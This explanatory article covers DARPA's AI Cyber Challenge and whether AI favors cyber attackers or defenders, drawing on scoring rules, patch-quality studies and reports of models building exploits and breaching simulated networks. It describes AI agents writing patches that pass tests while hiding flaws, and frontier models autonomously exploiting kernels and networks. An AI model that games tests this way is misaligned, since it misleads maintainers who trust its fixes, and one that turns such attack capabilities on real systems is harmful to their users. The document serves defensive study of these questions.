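# DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and the debate over whether AI favors cyber attackers or defenders

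## What did DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge test, and what did it find?

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a contest for software that finds and repairs security flaws without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Defense Department's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, its civilian counterpart for medicine. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final, whose results DARPA announced in August 2025 at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas. The teams' programs were known in the contest as cyber reasoning systems, and those of the finalists relied on large language models to varying degrees. They were tested on open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of that code, and hospitals, banks and utilities depend on it.

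The results soon became part of a wider debate about the offense–defense balance in computer security, which compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to stop the attack. AI complicates that balance because maintainers and intruders can use the same search for software flaws, either to repair them or to exploit them.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to make it do harm, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. A proof of vulnerability is an input that triggers the flaw, usually by crashing the program. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw to gain access, control or data. A patch is a code change meant to remove the flaw. Fuzzing is a standard automatic way to look for flaws by running a program on large numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail.

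### One challenge, from code to patch

The final ran for about 143 hours without human intervention. In *SoK*, a systematic analysis by members of several teams and the contest's organizers, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 48 scored challenges from 24 open-source projects, 14 written in C and 10 in Java. The smallest project had 16,000 lines of code and the largest, the network analyzer Wireshark, had 4.9 million. The organizers added 63 synthetic vulnerabilities to these projects. They wrote most of them by hand, modeling them on old flaws, so that the answers could not have been in any language model's training data. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

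In 16 challenges, the systems had to search a whole project. The other 32 imitated a more common task, checking whether a developer's proposed change to existing code is safe.

The challenges built on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were of this second kind. *AIxCC curl details* (2025), a blog post by curl's maintainer on daniel.haxx.se, describes one of them. The organizers added code that reads the "X-Powered-by" header from a web server's reply and copies its value into a 64-byte block of memory. A longer value runs past the end of the block into adjacent memory. Each system had six hours and received the source code, the proposed change, and tools for building and testing the program. Those tools included harnesses, small programs that feed data into a chosen part of the software.

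Each team's system handled the challenges differently. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han et al., 2025) describes the winning system, built by Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities. When Atlantis received a challenge, it compiled the code, set aside part of its budget and started several fuzzers, along with language-model agents that studied the code and wrote candidate inputs. For example, a reply with an overlong header would trigger the curl flaw. When an input caused a crash, Atlantis ran it again to confirm the result. It also checked that the old code, without the proposed change, did not crash in the same way, and it discarded inputs that repeated an earlier discovery. It then submitted the input as a proof of vulnerability and passed it to patching agents. For a flaw like curl's, the obvious repair is to check the length before copying. Once a patch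 had passed its tests, Atlantis submitted it with a "bundle", a statement that the patch and the proof concern the same flaw.

Theori (2025), the security company that came third, used fuzzing mostly as a backup. Its system had language models read the code and list suspected flaws, rated each one for about a tenth of a cent, and spent around 50 cents on a closer look at the most promising fifth. One agent then tried to write an input that would trigger the flaw while another wrote the patch.

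The organizers' servers applied each patch, rebuilt the program and ran its functional tests. After the deadline, the organizers tested each patch against every crashing input for the flaw, both their own and those from all seven teams, and a patch earned points only if it stopped all of them. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) explains that the aim was to reward patches that fixed the root cause over patches that filtered out one particular input. Some patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong.

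### Why repair earned more than discovery

Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a proof of vulnerability was worth 2 points at the start of a challenge, declining to 1 at the deadline, and a patch was worth 6, declining to 3. Systems could earn up to 1 more point by judging whether a bug report from the organizers was genuine. They could also submit a bundle linking related items, which could earn up to 7 points if correct and lose up to 7 if incorrect. A system that immediately found a flaw, fixed it and correctly linked the proof to the patch would earn 2 points for the proof, 6 for the patch and 4 for the bundle. To earn the other 3 bundle points, it also had to link one of the organizers' bug reports.

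The organizers then multiplied the total for each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of the system's submissions that were accurate. This made the penalty small for occasional mistakes but large for guessing. A system that was right half the time lost 6% of its points, while one that was right a fifth of the time lost 41%. Theori lost 16.3 points this way and would otherwise have finished second.

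According to Zhang and colleagues, the weights follow an estimate of how much of a developer's time each result saves. A good patch saves maintainers more time than a proof, which leaves them to fix the problem themselves. A wrong bundle is penalized because it misdirects them. Andrew Carney, who managed the program, gave another reason for favoring patches in DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025). Plenty of people were already automating discovery, Carney said, but "patching is where we really change the game". In the 2024 semifinal, a system could score for a patch only if it had produced its own proof. This put systems that were better at repair than at discovery at a disadvantage, so the organizers dropped the condition for the final.

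### Results

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 synthetic vulnerabilities and patched 43. DARPA first put the total at 70, so the slides for the prize ceremony (Carney, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*) list the shares as 77% and 61%. An editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) corrects the total to 63, the figure used in the table.

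| Synthetic vulnerabilities | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

The corrected announcement still contains a slip. It gives 68% as the share patched "of the vulnerabilities identified", but 68% is the share of all the planted flaws. Of the flaws they identified, the systems patched 80%. The difference matters for how one reads the progress between the two rounds. Repair appears to have leapt from 25% to 68%, yet the systems in the semifinal had already patched about two-thirds of what they found. Most of the leap came from finding more flaws to repair. (The comparison is rough in any case, since the two rounds used different projects and different rules for patches.)

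No single system came close to finding as many flaws as all the systems combined. Team Atlanta found 43, and Lacrosse, the last-placed team, found one. The teams together also patched 43 flaws, but the match is a coincidence.

DARPA announced an average cost of about $152 "per competition task" and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay to people who report flaws. But Carney's slides show that a "task" was any one successful submission (a proof, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a bundle), so each team could complete several tasks for a single flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. That overstates what one user would pay, because seven systems were doing the same work in parallel. Team Atlanta spent $103,300, or about $2,400 for each planted flaw it found. Neither total includes the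 cost of the two years spent building the systems.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. In August 2025 DARPA reported 18 of these, with patches for 11, all in Java projects. The systems found six real flaws in C code but patched none of them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in 10 projects, 12 of them patched. *Hack to the Future* lists 27 candidates, all of which engineers reproduced. Woeste wrote that account as a staff member of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, the non-profit that handled the reports to maintainers.

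None of these sources explains why its number differs from the others. The most likely explanation is that checking continued for months after the ceremony, when DARPA's slides described disclosure as incomplete, and that the counts use different criteria. Woeste writes that some of the 27 turned out not to be security problems. The maintainers of Apache POI, for instance, tell users to expect any type of exception when the library processes a document, so a finding that it throws one is not a vulnerability by their standards. Developers had fixed other flaws before the reports arrived.

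### What the contest left out

For scoring, DARPA defined a vulnerability as something that enables a crash reachable through a harness. No system had to turn a crash into an exploit, so the contest did not measure how many of the 54 flaws an intruder could have used, or what resources that would have taken. The harnesses also helped the systems considerably. The projects came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, or the organizers added them to it, so the systems began with working entry points into the code. Five further challenges had no harnesses and did not count towards the score.

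Nor did anyone attack the systems or their patches. A crashing input from one team could make another team's patch fail, so daniel.haxx.se's description of competitors trying to "poke holes" in one another's patches is true in a limited sense. But the teams had found those inputs by searching the original code. No system looked for a way around a rival's patch, and Zhang and colleagues list such a format among the ideas for future contests. The patches also stayed inside the competition, where they could score without being accepted by a maintainer, released, or installed on any computer that ran the software.

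Many of the planted flaws were fairly easy. Zhang and colleagues ran standard techniques on each flaw separately, under laboratory conditions. Ordinary fuzzing on many processors triggered 34 of the 63, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, correctly repaired 33 when given the crashing input. The maintainer of curl called the flaws in that project "rather straight forward" but said other projects might have had harder ones.

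The language models were still useful, because six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzing had missed. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where an input often has to follow an elaborate format to reach the flaw. Language models could work out the format by reading the code. They also did well when a proposed code change narrowed down where to look.

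The final scores are a poor measure of these differences in skill because system stability accounts for most of the gap between teams. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for Trail of Bits, a security company. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but then nearly stopped scoring, probably because a Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's central machine ran out of memory. The team 42-b3yond-6ug came second in discovery but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how it submitted its work. The analysts estimate that a system that reliably applied the standard techniques would have placed in the top three.

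DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge tested attack as well as defense. In its final, on August 4, 2016, seven machines spent eleven hours attacking one another without human intervention. Each had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, write working exploits for them and patch its own copies, and it could study its rivals' patches and respond to their attacks. The programs ran on a simplified operating system made for the contest, which made it less realistic. AIxCC used real software but did not have competitors attack one another, so its results bear on the cost of finding and repairing flaws, not the cost of exploiting them.

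When DARPA announced the results, its director, Stephen Winchell, nonetheless made a claim about both attackers and defenders, saying that the technology "will give defenders a much-needed edge in identifying and patching vulnerabilities". The final is good evidence that machines can find and patch vulnerabilities quickly in real code. Whether this gives defenders an edge depends on what attackers can do with the same ability to find vulnerabilities, and on how soon patches reach the computers that need them.

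## Who gains when attackers and defenders can both search for flaws with AI?

A better search tool helps both attackers and defenders find more flaws. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) concluded that extra effort on both sides helps attackers when the overall amount of searching is low, and helps defenders once it is high.

If attackers and defenders each find only a few of the many flaws in a large program, they will rarely find the same ones, so the defender will be unaware of almost everything the attacker finds. Once each side can find most of the flaws, the defender already knows about nearly all of those the attacker finds. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border. Half a wall gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because an invader can go around it.

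In their model, a program has N flaws. The attacker's effort, A, is measured by the number of flaws it is expected to uncover, and so is the defender's, D. The attacker can then expect to hold this many zero-days:

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

An attacker's gain depends on how many flaws the attacker finds and what share of them the defender has missed. Suppose there are ten flaws and the attacker wants one zero-day. If the defender has found one flaw, the attacker must find about 1.1 on average. If the defender has found five, the average rises to two, which is still less than half the defender's effort. If the defender has found nine, it rises to ten.

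This model treats a flaw as fixed as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, a flaw stays dangerous until someone repairs it, and even AIxCC's systems patched only 80% of the planted flaws they found. The following illustration, which is not Garfinkel and Dafoe's, therefore adds a repair rate. A program has 100 flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability p, the defender finds each one with probability q, and the defender repairs a share r of the flaws it finds. The attacker is left with 100 × p × (1 − q × r) usable flaws. The table assumes both sides have equally good tools, so p = q.

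| Usable flaws left to the attacker | Each side finds 10% | Each side finds 50% | Each side finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender repairs every find | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| Defender repairs 80% of finds | 9 | 30 | 25 |
| Defender repairs 80%, and both sides find the same flaws | 2 | 10 | 18 |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, the attacker's gain disappears by the time both sides find 90% of the flaws. If they repair 80% of their finds, the attacker still has almost three times as many usable flaws at that point as at the start. If they repair half or fewer, every improvement in searching leaves the attacker with more usable flaws.

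Calling the flaws "usable" overstates what attackers can do, because building an exploit takes a different ability from finding a flaw, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* points out. If attackers could exploit only one flaw in ten, every number in the table would be a tenth as large, but the pattern would stay the same.

### Overlap, timing and new code

The first two rows of the table assume that the two sides' discoveries are independent. If both sides use similar tools, they may find the same flaws, which helps the defender, as the last row shows. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automation might increase this overlap, so they called its short-term effect "ambiguous". In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, however, Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025) suggest that because language models' outputs are partly random, defenders could spend their time fixing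 one set of flaws while attackers exploit another.

There is some evidence for each view. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic searched for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it announced in April 2026. Anthropic ran many copies at once and told each to concentrate on a different file, partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. Copies of one model evidently tend to find the same flaws, but a simple instruction can make them search different places, and an attacker can give that instruction too. In AIxCC, where seven teams had built different systems, the systems together found 54 planted flaws, and the best one found 43 of them.

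The outcome also depends on who searches first. The formula gives the number of usable flaws left after both sides have finished, but an attacker who searches first can use every flaw it finds until the defender catches up. When tools find 90% of 100 flaws, the attacker has 90 to use during that time instead of 25. A head start helps the defender too. If the defender's tools find 90% of the flaws while the attacker's still find 10%, and the defender repairs 80% of the flaws it finds, the attacker is left with about three.

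Anthropic tried to create such a head start through Project Glasswing, which first gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers. How long the lead lasts depends on how soon attackers get a similar model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in its tests. It later measured a shorter gap, but cautioned that open-weight models might not match the latest advances as quickly.

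New code brings new flaws, so neither side ever finishes searching. To extend the illustration, suppose developers add 10 flaws a month, both sides search the whole program every month, and the defender repairs 80% of the flaws it finds. If each side's tools find 10% of the flaws, the program settles at about 125 flaws, and the attacker has 11 or 12 usable ones each month. If both sides' tools then jump to 90%, the attacker has about 32 in the first month, 11 in the second and 6 in the third, and the number eventually settles between 3 and 4. The attacker gains at first because the program has a backlog of old flaws, but ends up with fewer usable flaws than before once the defender has cleared most of that backlog.

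This version is more favorable to defenders than real life is. Flaws that survive several searches are probably harder to find, so later searches would find a smaller share of those that remain. It also assumes that each repair reaches every user immediately. But it shows how a short-term advantage for attackers could become a long-term advantage for defenders without any change in the tools.

### Forecasts and the reasons behind them

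Carlini and colleagues expect language models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers will be able to fix bugs before new code ships. In the short run, they write, attackers could gain if AI companies release their models carelessly, and the transition "may be tumultuous regardless". They cite fuzzing as a precedent. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people worried that attackers would use them to find more flaws. Attackers did, but fuzzing is now a routine part of defending open-source software.

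The precedent is weaker than it looks because a fuzzer only produces a crash, and someone then has to work out whether and how the flaw can be exploited. Mythos Preview can do much of that work itself. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the view that its models will eventually make software safer, although it openly describes in the same post what they can do for an attacker.

*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay by Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier on Schneier on Security, is more pessimistic about the near future. It argues that attackers already had the advantage and that AI agents "threaten to tip the scales completely". Defenders can no longer count on having time to patch after a flaw becomes known, it argues, or on attackers being unable to exploit a flaw whose details are secret. The essay adds that AI can give an average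 criminal abilities that used to be rare just by working faster than human hackers or attacking more targets at once, even if it doesn't surpass them at everything.

The same essay outlines a way out in four phases, which it presents as speculation. First, AI makes individual researchers more productive. Companies then start searching for flaws continuously. Next, developers use AI to find and fix flaws as they write software, so that many never reach users. Finally, organizations find and patch flaws in the software they run without waiting for the vendor, which raises questions about whether the patches are correct and who is liable if they break something.

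Potter and colleagues also expect attackers to benefit first, and they offer more evidence. They reviewed 183 papers and reports published up to August 2025 and found AI used in real attacks, but no work on using it to install patches. They also surveyed experts, who rated AI's likely effect from 0 (only attackers benefit) to 100 (only defenders benefit). The average was 34.2 for the next two years, 43.6 for five years and 49.8, or nearly even, for ten. Respondents disagreed a lot, and about 29% expected defenders to benefit more even within two years. The sample was small and informal. The researchers emailed colleagues, who passed the survey on, and only 34 of the 129 people who opened it finished it.

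One argument Potter and colleagues make is that nearly every defensive ability has an offensive use, so a model that can write patches can also write exploits. That is true, but it shows only that both sides gain. They argue that attackers gain more because mistakes do more harm to defenders. An attacker whose AI-written exploit fails can try again, whereas a bad patch can break a hospital's or a bank's systems, so defenders have to check AI's work before using it. In September 2026 Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a similar point, as reported by Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*: defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

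*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), takes a different view of the past, holding that AI has so far helped defenders on balance by letting them monitor more systems and respond to attacks in real time. It gives three reasons this could change. The first is, again, the consequences of mistakes. The second is that AI could carry out entire attacks at machine speed. The third is that the best models are expensive to run, so defenders may be unable to afford them for everything they have to protect, while attackers can pick one promising target.

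Anthropic's figures give some idea of that cost. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs over the operating system OpenBSD, which turned up several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. At that rate, a company would pay about $2 million to search a hundred systems of that size once. But many organizations use the same software, so they do not each have to pay for the search, and one maintainer's fix can protect all of them if they install it.

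In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considers how AI might affect nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's. Lohn does not say which side AI will favor overall, because some effects depend on the defender or the task. Small organizations cannot hire the best security staff, so expert-level AI could improve their defenses more than those of a large bank. An intruder inside a company's network cannot run a large model there without risking detection, while the defender can use as much computing power as the company will pay for. Defenders lose that advantage when the task is searching open-source code, because attackers can download the code and study it on their own machines.

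Lohn also considers the common belief that the best attackers will eventually get into any system. This is true only if there are always more flaws to find, and defenders using AI might find and fix most of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe make the same argument, and it has the same weak point here. Some equipment will never be repaired, so its r is zero. The news site CyberScoop describes skilled hacking groups exploiting forgotten firmware and routers whose manufacturers went out of business long ago.

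### Does an attacker need only one flaw?

The most common reason that Potter and colleagues' respondents gave for an attacker's advantage is that an attacker needs to find only one way in, while a defender has to secure everything. CNAS also makes this old argument. If this were the only factor, finding and fixing even 99% of flaws would achieve little.

Lohn gives the standard reply that a single flaw is rarely enough for a whole attack. An intruder may have to contact a machine without triggering the firewall, install software without triggering the antivirus program, and then copy data without anyone noticing the unusual traffic. A mistake at any stage can end the attempt. One exception was the Heartbleed flaw of 2014, which let anyone read private information directly from the memory of many websites' servers.

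An attacker has to get every step right within an attempt but needs only one successful attempt, which helps reconcile the two arguments. Suppose that an intrusion takes ten steps and that defenders have a 10% chance of catching the intruder at each one. They will miss most of what the intruder does, yet an attempt succeeds only about 35% of the time. If the attacker can make five independent attempts, however, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%.

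Cheap AI agents favor attackers by making it easier to try many times, but better detection can outweigh this. If defenders' chance of catching the intruder rises from 10% to 30% per step, a single attempt succeeds less than 3% of the time, and at least one of five attempts succeeds 13% of the time. Attempts are also not fully independent. As Lohn notes, each failure may expose the attacker's methods and equipment, which helps defenders block the next attempt. The claim that an attacker needs only one flaw is therefore too simple, but this objection holds only if somebody is watching the network and reacts in time.

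### Testing attack and defense

Few studies have measured how well AI can both attack and defend the same software. BountyBench, a benchmark from May 2025, gave AI agents known flaws in real software and measured how often they could exploit or patch them. According to Potter and colleagues, agents using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 67.5%, while the best patching agents, including one from OpenAI, fixed around 90%. The higher patching rate may not mean that defenders are ahead, because the two figures come from different agents and the test for patches was fairly lenient. A patch had to keep the program working and stop an exploit that a person had written. On SecCodePLT, a benchmark that checks patches by fuzzing the repaired program, top agents succeeded less than 30% of the time. The tasks differ in other ways too, but blocking one known attack is easier than removing the flaw.

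AI models have become much better at exploiting flaws since then. In March 2026 Anthropic still described its model Opus 4.6 as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". When Carlini and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. Mozilla had already patched these flaws, so the experiment measured the ability to build exploits, not to find new flaws. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits. General improvements in coding and reasoning gave it this skill and also made it better at writing patches.

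Another of their experiments gives some evidence on a question AIxCC left open, whether AI can turn a crash into an exploit. They ran Mythos Preview on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, the service that also supplied projects for the contest. The model produced around 600 crashes, and in ten cases it gained full control over what the program did next, which Opus 4.6 had not done once. Most of the crashes were still far from a usable attack, but the programs were fully patched and the model had only one try at each entry point.

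AISI tests a later stage, when an attacker moves through a whole network. It runs these tests on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for practicing attacks. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI reported that a newer version then completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The model began with access to the network, which no one was defending. AISI's researchers said at the time that they could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

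Models passed a harder test within eight months. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke through in every run they completed, without human help, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

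The Zero Energy result weakens the argument that intrusions are hard because they take many steps. The models completed the steps in hours, whereas CNAS wrote in 2025 that a sophisticated attack took months of planning and thousands of hours of labor. But no security team was watching the network, so the test does not show how often defenders would have caught the models during the attack. AISI also did not report a matching test of AI as a defender. At $50 a run, a company could also afford to attack its own network repeatedly and close the routes it found.

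Attacks on real organizations have so far been less sophisticated. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Many of the attackers used software written to test an organization's defenses, combined with cheap open models. The agency said none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model excludes such weaknesses because it covers only flaws that defenders have yet to discover.

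## Can repairs keep up with AI-driven discovery and exploitation?

To protect a hospital or bank from a software flaw, somebody has to find the flaw and write a correct patch. The maintainers then have to accept the patch and release a new version, and the hospital or bank has to install it. AIxCC automated only finding flaws and writing patches. Since then, AI has made flaws much easier to find, so all the later stages have more flaws to handle.

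### Patches that pass their tests and are still wrong

The contest's systems wrote patches and had a language model revise each one until it passed the system's own tests. Passing can show that a particular crash has stopped, but not that the flaw is gone or that the program still works properly, because tests cover only part of what a program does.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a patch for libavif, an image-handling library, that stopped a crash but produced the wrong colors along edges. The patch mishandled neighboring pixels, which affect the conversion from one color format to another, and no test checked for this. In other cases the crash stopped but the flaw remained. For instance, when a program was stuck in an infinite loop, AI agents often limited the number of repetitions instead of correcting the error that kept the loop running. Such a limit could also cut off the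 processing of a long but harmless file.

To find out how common these mistakes are, security experts reviewed patches from two general-purpose agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a simple agent from Team Atlanta's system. Of the patches that had passed every automatic check, the experts rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%). The more accurate contest systems had lower error rates, 16% for Team Atlanta and 21% for Trail of Bits. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, since the contest systems could choose which patches to submit.

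The systems with fewer errors ran extra checks, such as testing each patch against several crashing inputs, fuzzing the repaired program, or having a language model criticize the patch. Shellphish, a university team that fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, submitted no wrong patches, although Zhang and colleagues think this partly reflects which flaws it happened to patch. More automated checking helps, but people still found errors that it had missed, and their time was expensive. Reviewing Claude Code's patches, which cost about $120 in model fees, took a person-week.

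Those results come from 2025 models. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (2026), Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on patching six serious flaws, including ones in Google Chrome, the Exim mail server and the Linux kernel. All six became public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the official fixes in training. Depending on the run, a model had a single attempt, could check and revise its work, or could explore freely. The researchers also varied how complete and accurate the instructions were.

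The researchers counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change the program's behavior. By this standard, both models had "a low rate" of success. The researchers had expected the models to leave the flaw in place or add a new one more than 30% of the time, and they say the results were worse than that. They conclude that a highly automated repair process is currently more likely to change how a program behaves, hide a flaw or create one than to fix the original flaw.

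Six flaws are too few to support such a broad conclusion. The researchers deliberately chose ones whose official patches were complicated and touched several parts of the code, so the success rate on ordinary flaws is probably higher. The two models also graded the patches, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. All three researchers work for 1Password, which sells password managers and other security products, and they released their own tool for testing AI patches along with the paper. The study shows that newer models still make the same kinds of mistakes when the repair is hard, but not that models have become worse at repair since AIxCC, where many flaws had textbook fixes.

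### Hundreds of patches at once

In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a search of the Linux kernel for flaws that let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. The search was far larger than anything in the contest. AI agents called scouts and analysts looked for possible flaws, and later stages confirmed each one, tested whether it was exploitable and wrote a patch.

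Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents examined 2,308 possible flaws, reproduced 1,724 and built 1,169 working exploits. Many of these overlapped, leaving 948 distinct vulnerabilities, each with a proposed patch. The total cost was $1.21 million, or about $1,280 per vulnerability, a figure that Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, also reports. That covers both the exploit and the patch, so an attacker with the same model could expect similar costs, although OpenAI had not released it.

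In July an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had found 166 such flaws at about $3,100 each. The October run found more than five times as many at less than half the cost per flaw, even though kernel developers had spent three more months fixing and strengthening the code. This weakens the hope that defenders will soon run out of flaws to fix. In the earlier illustration of usable flaws, the backlog shrank because the tools stayed the same after one big improvement. If models keep improving, each new one may find flaws that the last one missed.

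Maintainers had accepted few of the fixes by the time OpenAI published its results. According to Radar Digital, at the end of the ten days of searching and analysis, the kernel already contained fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws. Another 43 had patches in preparation, and developers were publicly discussing 299. At least 545 had not reached any of these stages. Some of the progress came from the kernel community's own work rather than OpenAI's reports.

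Ten days is a short time, so these numbers are weak evidence of how many fixes maintainers will eventually accept. OpenAI's researchers were also checking results before sending them on, and had sent hundreds, starting with the most serious. But an attacker can use an exploit as soon as it works, while a patch protects nobody until someone has reviewed, released and installed it. Public discussion of an unfixed flaw may also help attackers find it.

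If the patches were wrong as often as those of the two accurate contest systems, between 150 and 200 of the 948 would be defective. OpenAI used a newer model on different flaws, so the true number could be much lower or higher. Either way, the maintainers have to review every patch because they cannot know in advance which are defective.

For several years, each Linux kernel release fixed about 500 CVEs (entries in a public catalog of known vulnerabilities). In 2026 the number rose to nearly 2,000, according to figures from Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer (TechSpot, 2026). A new release comes out every nine or ten weeks, so that is roughly 30 CVEs a day. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers as being "completely overwhelmed".

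The numbers are less alarming than they look because kernel developers assign a CVE to almost any bug that might affect security, and most of these bugs are low priority. The flaws counted have also been fixed, so the rise reflects faster repair as well as faster discovery. Even if the maintainers were overwhelmed, they were fixing about four times as many flaws per release as before.

By November there were signs that AI was taking on some of the extra work. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) reports that developers made a record 19,671 changes in the period for adding new code to version 7.4. A week later Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still has the final say on its code, suggested that the number of patches might have peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). Linuxiac's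 *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) reports that he was encouraged by how many fixes developers had written with AI. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports in BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs inside it.

Linux is close to a best case, however, because many companies pay people to work on it. A project with one or two volunteers could not handle a fourfold increase. Some of the larger companies therefore try to do more of the work before contacting maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects, an average of about 16 per project.

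OpenAI runs a similar program with Trail of Bits, which came second in AIxCC. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* explains that Trail of Bits engineers reviewed every finding by hand before sending it to a maintainer, because even the best models produce many false alarms. The engineers reproduced the evidence, removed duplicates, reassessed how serious each flaw was and wrote patches in the form the maintainers preferred. The maintainers still decided what to use. This reduces the maintainers' work, but it shifts much of that work to people at Trail of Bits. Mierczuk and colleagues chose two patches from this program as a case study in the limits of AI-written repairs, so expert review may not catch everything.

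Small projects could instead run the AIxCC finalists' systems themselves, since the code is open source. Zhang and colleagues point out that these systems ran on large cloud clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, whereas a volunteer needs something cheap that runs on one machine. The OSS-CRS project has begun to adapt them, but maintainers would still have to connect them to how they test and accept code.

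### Why a fix can put slow updaters at risk

Once maintainers accept a patch in an open-source project, anyone can compare the old code with the new. If the patch for the planted flaw in curl adds a check on the length of a header, a reader can tell that the old version did not check it. Attackers then know where to look on every computer that still runs the old version. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on the systems that need it.

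Users can't close part of this gap themselves because there is no update to install yet. Developers usually fix a flaw first in the main branch, the copy of the code they are working on, and then have to copy the fix into each older version that people still use. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses research on cases where developers never copied the fix, so it is public but the released software is still vulnerable. Such cases used to be very hard to find, but attackers and researchers can now find them easily.

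Poor coordination can have the same effect. Copy Fail, one of the six flaws in the 1Password study, became public in April 2026. One complaint was that Theori, which came third in AIxCC, had apparently warned only the kernel's developers. Researchers usually also warn the major distributions, which package Linux for users, so they can have updates ready.

AI makes the patch gap more dangerous by reducing the work needed to turn a fix into an attack. LinuxSecurity describes K-Repro, a project that gave AI agents the public patches for 100 exploitable kernel flaws and asked them to reproduce the flaws. The agents could do parts of this work that used to require experienced researchers. Newer models can often build an exploit as well. Anthropic notes that Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits used flaws that the next version of the browser had already fixed. Anyone who had not yet installed that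 version would still have been exposed.

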